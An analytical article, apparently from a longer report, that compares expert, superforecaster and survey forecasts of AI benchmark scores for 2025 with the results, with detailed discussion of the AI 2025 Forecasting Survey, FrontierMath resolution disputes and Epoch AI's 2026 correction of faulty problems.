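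The experts may also have known more, perhaps including companies' unpublished results. In the Hypermind contest, at least one person knew GPT-4's MMLU score long before the model's release. Of the three benchmarks, MMLU is also the one on which the two groups differ most. But the ratio is even larger for the olympiad, and no one in 2022 could have learned from an unreleased system how the 2025 olympiad would go. Secret scores might therefore explain part of the MMLU result, but they can't explain the overall pattern.

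Public knowledge is a more likely explanation. An AI expert in 2022 would probably have known why Minerva had done so well and how much room there was to improve on it. Steinhardt listed such improvements in July 2022, and his forecast for MATH was close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also contrasts his predictions, which were informed by machine learning, with those of Hypermind's generalists. But it counts the Metaculus crowd, which anyone could join, among the best forecasters too. Expertise therefore seems to have been useful but not necessary for a good forecast.

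If the experts' advantage came from public knowledge, they should have passed some of it on during four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views on existential threats, despite rewards for persuasion. The superforecasters may have heard the arguments and not been convinced. Or few of them may have heard the arguments properly, since experts dropped out and the comment threads were slow and anonymous. One participant said he had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth, but the format did not provide for them.

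The explanation that fits the most results is that superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. They are known for starting from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and moving away from them only when the evidence is strong. This works well on most questions about world events, because most things stay roughly as they were. It would have made their forecasts too low on the AI tests but more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture, and both happened. The tournament teams' written arguments against rapid AI progress included the poor record of past forecasts about advanced AI and the possibility that making models larger would stop improving them.

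Reliance on base rates is a weak explanation for the low forecasts, because AI benchmarks had their own base rate of rapid improvement. The best MATH score had just risen by more than 43 points in a year. Anyone starting from that recent history would have forecast a large rise, as Steinhardt did. Superforecasters whose forecasts were too low must have given more weight to some other history, perhaps the many earlier promises about AI that came to nothing, or assumed that such a sudden jump would not happen again. Their mistake was then in which past they chose for comparison, since other forecasters also looked at the past and did better.

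Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' answers, so reciprocal scoring would have favoured them, but experts gave better forecasts of the four AI results. Superforecasters were also more sceptical of fast progress. Hadshar thought that if skill at predicting others' answers does go with accuracy, it would justify giving superforecasters' forecasts more weight. She also noted that their lead came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

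A later study may appear to show the reverse pattern. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked people to forecast the results of a 2025 trial in which 153 beginners attempted three laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and some with AI models as well. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed all three tasks, while the median superforecaster had expected 16% and the median virologist 40%. Most forecasters overestimated how well the beginners would do, and the superforecasters as a group were closest.

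Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% of the beginners to succeed with the internet alone, while the superforecasters expected 8% and the result was 6.6%. The two groups nearly agreed on how much AI would help. The virologists expected it to raise the success rate by about 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters by about 8.

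## The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey and its five benchmarks

The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey collected forecasts of scores on five benchmarks for 31 December 2025, from people who answered about a year ahead. Its forecasts are easier to check than those from the 2022 tournament and the virology study, which yielded only a few AI results, most with forecasts published as probabilities or years rather than scores. The survey's median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. These forecasts were far more accurate than the 2021 forecasts for MATH, although most respondents already expected very fast progress.

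### Who answered the survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked people to record their expectations before the results came in. The organisers said they ran it because people in the field were arguing in late 2024 about whether AI progress was about to stall. Every question was optional, and answers were private by default, though people who scored well could appear on a public leaderboard.

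Besides the five benchmarks, the organisers asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI would give its models, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about AI. They chose benchmarks with some connection to AI research because they worry that AI systems able to do this research could speed up progress dramatically. RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench involve a lot of programming. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and FrontierMath are less closely connected to AI research.

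Epoch AI found that most of the 421 respondents were fairly junior. Although 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, only about one in seven of all respondents had more than five years of it.

They also expected human-level AI soon. Half of them thought that by 2030 there would be machines able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected such machines by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad for humanity. (Epoch AI's account of the definition omits "cognitive" and so seems to cover physical work too, but the word is in the question as Binksmith and colleagues reproduce it.)

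If anything, such a group would probably overestimate progress, so where its forecasts were too low, the typical AI researcher's would probably have been even lower. Forecasts that were about right are little evidence of what anyone else would have predicted. Several well-known respondents, including the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, also shared their forecasts, which may have drawn their followers to the survey. If some followers copied those forecasts, the survey contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

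Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and decided how each question resolved, so he kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard, which ranks 413 people. According to the AI Futures Project, his colleagues Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st. Most resolutions only required looking up a published score, which left little room for favouritism, but a few required judgement. Epoch AI wrote its review of the results with both of the organising groups, so the review is not an outside audit.

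### The median forecasts and the results

The table below compares the median forecasts with the results Epoch AI reported, using the best scores after OpenAI announced o3 as the starting point. Errors are in percentage points except for RE-Bench, where the starting code for each problem scores 0, an engineer's reference solution scores 1, and a better solution scores more than 1.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Signed error | Gain ratio |
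|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 1.04 |

For OSWorld, for example, the gain ratio is

$$\frac{72.6 - 24.5}{60 - 24.5} = \frac{48.1}{35.5} \approx 1.35$$

so the score rose about a third more than the median respondent expected.

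Four of the five ratios are above 1, but only two clearly show that progress was faster than forecast. The errors on the other two, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, are smaller than the differences that come from choosing another tester or another way of running the model. Progress on the fifth benchmark was slower than forecast. The median ratio is 1.06, whereas the first MATH forecast in the Hypermind contest had a ratio of 7.5 over a shorter period.

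Two of the ratios depend heavily on the starting score. If SWE-bench Verified is measured from 55% instead of o3's disputed 71.7%, the ratio is 0.78, meaning forecasters still overestimated the gain, but by less. If Cybench is measured from the 45% that the organisers had missed, the ratio is 2.2, which makes the forecasts look worse. Switching from percentage points to log-odds has less effect, giving ratios of 1.9 for Cybench and 0.5 for SWE-bench Verified.

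Like the survey's forecasters, AI Futures Project overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar shortfall against the group's own scenario of rapid AI progress.

Metaculus users could answer the same questions, but in one snapshot of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, each benchmark question had only three to five forecasters. Their forecasts were 1.01 for RE-Bench, 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% for Cybench, 52.3% for OSWorld and 14% for FrontierMath. The snapshot probably dates from before OpenAI announced o3, because few people would have forecast 14% on FrontierMath after OpenAI had claimed about 25%. There were too few forecasters to conclude much, but they made almost exactly the same mistake on Cybench as the survey's respondents.

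### Why the Cybench forecasts were too low

Cybench's 40 hacking tasks come from four competitions. For each task, the fastest professional team took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. Each task was solved by at least one human team, so a score of 100% was possible in principle.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. From these explanations, Epoch AI guessed that the error had two main causes. One was that respondents did not work out where scores would go if the recent trend continued, and instead called the tasks hard, which does not imply any particular score. The other was that many respondents expected AI companies to withhold high scores. A model that does well on hacking exercises may also be good at real attacks, so publishing a high score invites scrutiny.

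That second argument, which was about what companies would publish rather than what their models could do, was sensible but turned out to be wrong. Anthropic itself reported the best score. Its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks, as Planned Obsolescence notes. Anthropic had not reimplemented the fortieth, but this hardly matters because the score on all 40 would have been either 80% or 82.5%. Epoch AI thinks the same belief may also have slightly lowered respondents' forecasts of OpenAI's risk rating for chemical and biological weapons.

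The wrong starting score probably made the forecasts less accurate. The median respondent thought the best score was 35% and expected it to rise by 27 points, to 62%. Adding 27 points to the true figure of 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. This correction only makes sense for respondents who estimated a rise from the starting score. Someone who reasoned that about 15 of the 40 tasks would still be too difficult for AI at the end of 2025 would have answered about 62% whatever the starting score.

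By May 2025 there were clear signs that the forecast would be too low. o1 had solved 23% of OpenAI's own set of professional-level hacking tasks, but o3 solved 58% and Deep Research, OpenAI's system for long research assignments, solved 70%. Nobody had yet published a Cybench score for o3 or Deep Research, but Binksmith and colleagues expected both to beat o1 by a considerable margin.

Some respondents foresaw the rise in Cybench scores. Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo did particularly well on that benchmark compared with other forecasters. But Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they forecast scores that were too high. They may therefore have done well on Cybench more because they expected rapid AI progress in general than because they knew about hacking.

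### How solid the RE-Bench and OSWorld results are

The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 was very close to the result of 1.13, but that result is not very reliable because it comes from a partial test of one model.

RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems, such as fine-tuning a small language model or making code run faster on a graphics chip. METR, which built the benchmark, had 70 skilled machine-learning engineers try the problems. With eight hours, the median engineer scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. Taking the best of eight such attempts gave a score of 1.27.

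At the end of 2024, the best AI score was 0.61, achieved by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR gave the model 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and kept the best. The median respondent expected AI to close about three-quarters of the gap between that score and the best human score within a year.

The final figure of 1.13 belongs to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested on only five of the seven problems. If $x$ is the average score it would have had on the other two, its score on the whole benchmark would be

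$$\frac{5 \times 1.13 + 2x}{7}$$

This comes to 0.98 if the average on the missing problems is 0.6, which would make the forecast too high, and 1.24 if the average is 1.5, which would make it too low. Both averages are possible, since the estimated maximum scores on individual problems range from 1.25 to 2.53.

Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, neither of which was evaluated, would have scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Testing more models can only raise the best score, so the recorded one is, if anything, too low. We can therefore safely conclude only that the forecast was roughly right, and its agreement with the result to within 0.03 is partly luck.

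Respondents who forecast a RE-Bench score of 1.2 or more tended to argue that companies would optimise their models for this kind of task, and that the problems suit reasoning models because a system gets quick feedback on whether a change has helped. Those who expected less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and some called their answer a naive guess. People in between mostly extrapolated past progress, but they arrived at different numbers, and it's often unclear which data they used. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average estimated maximum score for the seven problems. The survey listed those maximums, so these respondents had probably not looked at them.

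Traders on Manifold's version of the question were more optimistic than the survey's respondents. An early, thinly traded snapshot of *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* had an implied median of about 1.28.

OSWorld poses a different difficulty because the test changed during the year. It has more than 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document or copying slides. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them, typically in about two minutes each. The median forecast of 60% again implied that AI would close about three-quarters of the gap with people. The best AI score was 72.6%, which nominally closed the whole gap.

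The starting score of 24.5%, the students' 72.4% and the final 72.6% do not all come from the same version of OSWorld, because its developers update it continuously. A major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks. The developers have since altered the instructions for about 10% of the tasks, and roughly another 10% rely on live data from the web. If the July update mainly repaired faulty tasks, some of the 48-point rise came from those repairs rather than from better models, but if it made the tasks harder, the true improvement was larger than 48 points.

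After the year ended, Epoch AI also corrected the official OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The correction doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 points and raised the gain ratio from 1.18 to 1.35. This makes OSWorld weaker evidence of underestimation than Cybench, where the 40 tasks stayed the same and the error was larger.

Respondents' forecasts for OSWorld varied widely, mostly because they disagreed about how hard the tasks were. Optimists thought the tasks posed engineering problems that would be solved with time and effort. Pessimists thought the tasks required a good understanding of images, which language models tend to lack. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, though few people would have known this at the time.

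### How often the 80% intervals contained the result

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast. Fewer than 40% of those who answered a benchmark question gave a usable one.

| Benchmark | Usable intervals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

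Altogether, 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated 80% intervals. Even on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, seven in ten intervals contained the result.

The OSWorld coverage figure of 85.8% is probably too high. Epoch AI's appendix still gives the old result of 66.3%, so its coverage figures may predate the correction to 72.6%. With the corrected result, intervals that ended between the two numbers would change from hits to misses. Some intervals that began above 66.3% would become hits, but probably not many, since the median forecast was 60%. A net loss of ten hits would reduce coverage to 78%.

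A more basic problem is that the 684 intervals are tested against only five results. By the rough calculation in the first section, those five may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent results.

Averaging over people can also hide bad calibration. Suppose 60% of respondents gave intervals wide enough to almost always contain the result, and the other 40% gave narrow ones that contained it about half the time. Total coverage would be close to 80%, even though neither group was well calibrated. Ruling this out would require following the same people over many unrelated questions. Respondents who entered an interval may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

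### Respondents who answered before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 had answered by then and 275 answered afterwards. The later forecasts were generally higher. On FrontierMath, the early median was too low and the later one somewhat too high, so the combined forecast was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

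Higher forecasts would have been more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, where the overall median was too low, but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was already too high. The organisers did not update the survey's starting scores until several weeks after it opened. Some people who explained their cautious SWE-bench forecasts were still reasoning from the outdated score of 55%, which may have made their forecasts more accurate.

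The leaderboard suggests that people who answered after o3 did better overall than those who answered before it. Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall and 8th among the early respondents, so only 8 of the top 41 had answered early. If timing had made no difference, about 14 would have. Larsen ranked 16th overall and 14th among the later respondents, so the top 16 included only two early respondents, compared with an expected total of about five.

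Later respondents were therefore more likely to finish near the top. The difference is moderate, and it may not come from the benchmark questions, because the ranking also includes questions about risk ratings, revenue and public opinion. It also doesn't show that later respondents were more skilled, since they had seen the results of a major new model and had a slightly shorter period to forecast. Cotra, who answered a week before the announcement, still came third.

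### Short and long timelines to human-level AI

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were not more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group's accuracy score averaged −0.014 and the second group's averaged +0.059, where higher is better. This difference is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from roughly −6 to 2. Epoch AI's test of the difference had a p-value of 0.39, which means that if the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

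A tie would be expected if the true scores fell between the two groups' forecasts. The group with earlier dates would then have done better on Cybench and OSWorld, and the group with later dates on SWE-bench Verified. If progress in 2025 had been much faster or much slower, one group would have won clearly. So the tie shows that 2025 was a fairly ordinary year by these respondents' standards, and their views about AI could still have affected their forecasts.

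The AI Futures Project notes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. The qualifier is warranted because respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks at least as well, so the same reasoning would also support their dates.

Benchmark scores can't settle when human-level AI will arrive, because people also disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for human-level AI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how much progress towards human-level AI a rising benchmark score indicates. One might doubt that RE-Bench scores indicate much, because its problems are tidy and give quick feedback,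 whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running in parallel. Someone could correctly forecast a score of 1.13 on RE-Bench and still think that automated research is a long way off.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and later reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic on "pretty much every benchmark" except FrontierMath, where o3 passed the old best score by more than 20 points about a week after she answered. She saw this as the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. She thought she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but she could not check because she had not written down clear predictions.

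Cotra's third place shows that a forecaster can overestimate most of the benchmark scores and still beat nearly everyone else. The leaderboard covers all the questions, and a moderate error has little effect on a forecaster's rank when most others have made a larger one. Her ranking is also a reason not to read much into the direction of one person's errors in one year. In January 2026 she made new forecasts, and by March she described the ones about software engineering as "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*.

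Nearly everyone's revenue forecast for 2025 was much too low. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra forecast about $17 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

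## FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 and the disputes over resolving them

The AI 2025 survey predicted the FrontierMath result of 40.7% almost exactly, but its figure combined very different forecasts from two groups. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 typically forecast about 11%, and people who answered afterwards about 51%. The organisers and the traders on Manifold also had to settle which scores should count. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems, so it is now less clear what the 40.7% measured.

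### From under 2% to 40.7%

On 8 November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems it had developed with more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of six leading language models solved more than 2% of the problems, even with ample time to think and the ability to run Python code. The best models were already scoring over 90% on the MATH benchmark. The FrontierMath problems were unpublished, and most answers were large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess had less than a 1% chance of being right. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, called the ones he saw extremely challenging.

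Six weeks later OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. For most of 2025, the scores that Epoch AI measured itself were not much higher. By 17 October, the best single run it had seen scored 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 38%. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, and Aigazine reported that two versions of the model scored above 40%. The final 40.7% corresponds to 118 of the 290 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

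Nearly 12 points of the year's rise came in the last eleven weeks. If the survey question had been about the end of October, a forecast of 40% would have been about 11 points too high.

Some of the late rise may come from a change in the test procedure. On 13 November Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) for each problem, because models were increasingly running out, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains. GPT-5 had scored 25% under the old limit and scored 29% with the larger allowance. Part of that difference could be luck. For a score of 40.7% on 290 problems, the standard error is

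$$\sqrt{\frac{0.407 \times 0.593}{290}} \approx 0.029$$

or about 3 percentage points, so another set of equally hard problems could easily have produced 38% or 43%. The survey median's error of 0.7 points is much smaller than that.

### How o3 moved the forecasts

According to Epoch AI, the survey's median forecast was "around 30%" below the result before o3 and around 10% above it after o3. These figures must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24% had already passed the earlier median. If that median had been 30% below the result in relative terms, it would have been about 28%, which is higher than o3's score.

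The forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold moved even further. The table gives median forecasts, made at different times, of the best score by 31 December 2025.

| Forecasters | Time of forecast | Median | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, early respondents | before o3 | about 11% | about +30 |
| Metaculus, 5 people | probably before o3 | 14% | +27 |
| Survey, later respondents | to 20 January 2025 | about 51% | about −10 |
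| Metaculus, 15 people | early 2025 | 65.7% | −25 |
| Manifold | early 2025 | about 56% | about −15 |
| Metaculus | spring 2025 | 43.4% | −3 |
| Manifold | autumn 2025 | below 35% | more than +5 |
| Metaculus, 22 people | last estimate | 42.4% | −2 |

The early-2025 Metaculus forecast was the worst overestimate. Its lower quartile was 52%, so even the cautious forecasters were mostly too high. The score had jumped from 2% to 24% within weeks of the benchmark's launch, which seems to have persuaded people that the next jump would come soon, but the score took another year to rise 17 points. By spring, with more than half the year left, the Metaculus median had fallen to 43.4%, and the last estimate there was close to that. The groups of forecasters were small, so a few newcomers could have moved the median a long way.

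Manifold's original market split the possible scores into ranges that ended with 20% to 30% and 30% to 100%. After OpenAI's announcements, traders put 89% on the top range, where those who expected a score of 35% and those who expected 90% were making the same bet. Manifold opened a replacement whose first ranges were 0% to 35%, 35% to 40% and 40% to 45%. Manifold said it had not offered twenty narrow ranges from the start because that would have spread the traders' money too thinly.

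In an early snapshot of the replacement question, traders on Manifold put 38% on scores of 65% or more and 12% on the correct range, 40% to 45%. By autumn, when the best single run stood at 29%, they gave a 57% chance that the year would end below 35% and a 9% chance to the correct range. One trader who wanted to bet against a favoured answer admitted to having only "a vague intuition" about an OpenAI model at the end of the year, a few weeks before GPT-5.2 came out.

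Some forecasters had considered a much higher score. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No. In an undated snapshot of Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, which had nine traders, the probability of the same event was 6%. Traders thought it more plausible with a deadline one year later. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* was at 29% in mid-December 2024, just before o3 was announced, which is surprisingly high for a test on which the best score was 2%.

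The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had also expected higher scores. In May 2025 he wrote that scores would clearly exceed 50% by December, and he still thinks 75% was not an unreasonable forecast at the time. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. A model that could solve the undergraduate problems and most of the graduate ones might therefore score close to 75%.

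Epoch AI's reviewer says he made two mistakes in his forecast, which was too high. He gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump, and he assumed that the difficulty levels would separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't. Models can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, without the proof that makes it hard for a person. But correct guesses raise scores, so they don't explain why his forecast was too high. Models must also have failed many problems he thought they could solve. Epoch AI later audited the problems and found errors in a large share of them, which may also have contributed to the gap, though he could not have known about them when he made his forecast.

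### OpenAI's scores and Epoch AI's scores

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores differed even more for the smaller o3-mini than for o3. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported 32% when the model used Python, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own setup.

Both figures could have been reported honestly. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and organise its work) or more computing power per problem. OpenAI may also have tested on the 180 problems in an earlier version of the benchmark instead of the 290 in a later one.

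Traders on Manifold argued at length about the 32% score. One compared it to the SAT score of someone who had unlimited time and kept the best of ten attempts. Another replied that a system can make many attempts and choose among them without cheating, as long as it never sees the correct answers, and that the whole system's ability is what matters. The first trader's objection is fair when comparing models, since a score under one setup is a poor guide to a score under another. But the reply is more persuasive here, because the question was about the best score by *any* AI system and the rules allowed scaffolds and extra computation within limits.

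The choice of source could change when a question resolved. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* accepted any credible report, including a blog post, and resolved Yes on 31 January 2025 because of OpenAI's 32%. By Epoch AI's measurements, no model had passed 30% in a single run by mid-October. Using those measurements, the question would still have resolved Yes by December, but at least eight months later, and a similar question with a summer deadline would have resolved No.

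The choice of starting score also affects how far off the later survey respondents appear to have been. Starting from 24%, they forecast a rise of about 27 points, to about 51%. The actual rise, to 40.7%, was 17 points, a gain ratio of 0.62. Starting from Epoch AI's 18.7% for o3, the rise was 22 points and the ratio is 0.81. Adding 27 points to that lower start gives a forecast of about 46%, so the change of source could account for around half of the later respondents' 10-point error.

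### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. It commissioned and owns the first 300 questions, as Besiroglu and colleagues disclose in a conflict of interest statement. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the original benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI withholds the other 53.

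The worry is that OpenAI's models could have learned the answers in training, in which case they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI tested this with GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 model, which solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the ones whose solutions were withheld. Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison could miss an advantage of nearly 15 points. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points.

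On Tier 4, a later and harder set, however, GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the problems withheld from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved half of these but only 18% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in this result. On Tiers 1 to 3, comparing scores in this way can't detect every kind of advantage, because OpenAI has the wording of all the problems and could in principle have worked out the withheld solutions itself.

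If the survey's organisers had disqualified every OpenAI model because of this access, Gemini 3 Pro's 38% would still have counted, because OpenAI's access is exclusive and Google did not have the same advantage. The survey median would then have been about 2 points too high instead of 0.7 points too low. A few technical failures that Epoch AI marked as wrong answers may also have lowered Gemini's score by a point or so. The funding arrangement therefore makes little difference to the forecasters' record for 2025.

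### Whether Tier 4 counts

In the summer of 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems, two of which it made public. The survey question had asked only about "FrontierMath", which had three tiers when people answered. A trader on Manifold had asked what would happen if the benchmark grew, and Lifland, who resolved the survey's questions, said only the original problems would count.

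Including Tier 4 would have lowered the result by a few points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the 290 original private problems and 19% on the 48 private ones in Tier 4. Its combined score would have been

$$\frac{290 \times 38 + 48 \times 19}{338} \approx 35\%$$

A similar reduction in the final 40.7% would have moved Manifold's result from the 40% to 45% range to the range below it, and the survey's forecast would have looked slightly too high. Lifland's ruling was fairer to the survey respondents, who could not have known that the test would get harder.

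### Repeated attempts

Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. Measuring it requires checking every attempt against the answer key. The survey did not allow pass@*k* scores for FrontierMath, because a mathematician normally submits one answer.

Lifland distinguished pass@*k* from submitting the most common of many answers, as Minerva had done on MATH. The second method needs no answer key, and he thought it acceptable if it cost no more than a person. People can also try several approaches before committing to an answer.

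In October 2025, Epoch AI showed how much this rule matters. It did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems, and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

| Attempts per problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

GPT-5 scored 2 points higher than ChatGPT Agent with one attempt but 4 points lower with sixteen. Under a rule allowing sixteen attempts, the best score in October would have been 49%, higher than the single-attempt result at the end of the year. A user on the Metaculus question about 85% mentioned that systems had recently reached 49%, and may well have meant this figure.

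Epoch AI then pooled every run it had from all models and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. No usable system had scored 57%, because choosing the right model's answer for each problem would have required the answer key. The figure was more useful as a guide to what future models might do, since a better model may reliably solve a problem that current models solve only sometimes.

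Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less to GPT-5's score than the previous doubling, and the last added only 1.5 points. GPT-5 reached 46% after 32 runs, but would have reached 56% if every doubling had added as much as the first. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% and that all the models together would stay below 70%.

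A trader on Manifold took the 70% to mean that a single model could arguably reach that score, given enough resources. Another objected that 70% was an upper bound and that the models had actually solved 57%. By December, ten weeks later, the best single-run score had risen by 12 points but was still below the share of problems that the October models had solved between them, so neither number was a good forecast.

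The survey also barred models from having internet access that the humans lacked, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* calls web search legitimate because the problems are not public and mathematicians look up papers too. ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the October comparison with a search tool, and it solved 14 problems that no other system did. The disagreement over search did not affect the year-end result, because Epoch AI's standard setup gave models Python but no web search.

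### The price of a human mathematician

The survey's rule that a system could cost no more than a person was hard to apply to o3. OpenAI had not said how much it spent to score 25%, and its chart also showed a score of about 8% from what was probably a cheaper run. Lifland therefore had to estimate what score between 8% and 25% o3 could have reached for no more than a person would cost.

He first guessed that o3 cost $20 per problem at 8% and $10,000 at 25%. For people, he guessed $200 at the lower score, for about four hours of a graduate student's time, and $1,000 at the higher one, for about three days. He assumed that the logarithm of cost rises in a straight line with the score. If *s* is the score in per cent, the two costs are equal when

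$$20 \times 500^{(s-8)/17} = 200 \times 5^{(s-8)/17}$$

Dividing both sides by the second power of 5 and by 20 gives 100^((*s* − 8)/17) = 10, so the exponent is 1/2 and *s* is about 16%.

Lifland then decided that he had probably misread a remark by an Epoch AI employee, who seemed to be comparing total costs, not costs per problem. He changed the AI estimates to $7 and $1,200, and the same calculation gave about 24%. The survey took its starting score from this calculation, which is why Binksmith and colleagues marked the score as unconfirmed. Lifland's new reading of the remark changed the best eligible score by 8 points, moving it from one of Manifold's original ranges to the next.

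The cost rule probably mattered less by the end of 2025. Epoch AI allowed a model at most a million tokens per problem in its own runs, which should have cost far less than days of a mathematician's time. The rule could still matter a great deal if a company announced a record that used an enormous amount of computation. Systems can use any amount of computation under the rules of Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, so such a record could count there but be ineligible under the survey's rule.

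### Results reported after the deadline

Survey respondents forecast the best performance "as of" 31 December 2025, which might include a January score for a model that already existed in December. Manifold's question about passing 30% was clearer because it required the result to be reported before the deadline.

While evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, for example, Epoch AI found faults in two problems, and on 23 January 2026 it adjusted the scores of several models. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could credit answers that models had already submitted. The other was worded incorrectly, so Epoch AI had to rerun models on the corrected version. A regraded December answer seems to belong in the December result, but it is less clear which result should include an answer to the problem that Epoch AI reworded in January.

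None of this changed the survey's result, because the survey counted only Tiers 1 to 3. But regrading two problems could reverse the outcome of a yes-or-no question if the score is near the threshold. Question writers can avoid the ambiguity by specifying a date for the model's release and a later date for looking up the score.

### The June 2026 correction

By the time FrontierMath launched, a second group of reviewers had checked a random sample of its problems for Epoch AI and found errors in about 5% of them. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but used 10% as a cautious estimate of the total error rate. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice dated 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

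The human review that followed found even more errors. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, in which it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tiers 1 to 3, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5, together 43% of the 300.

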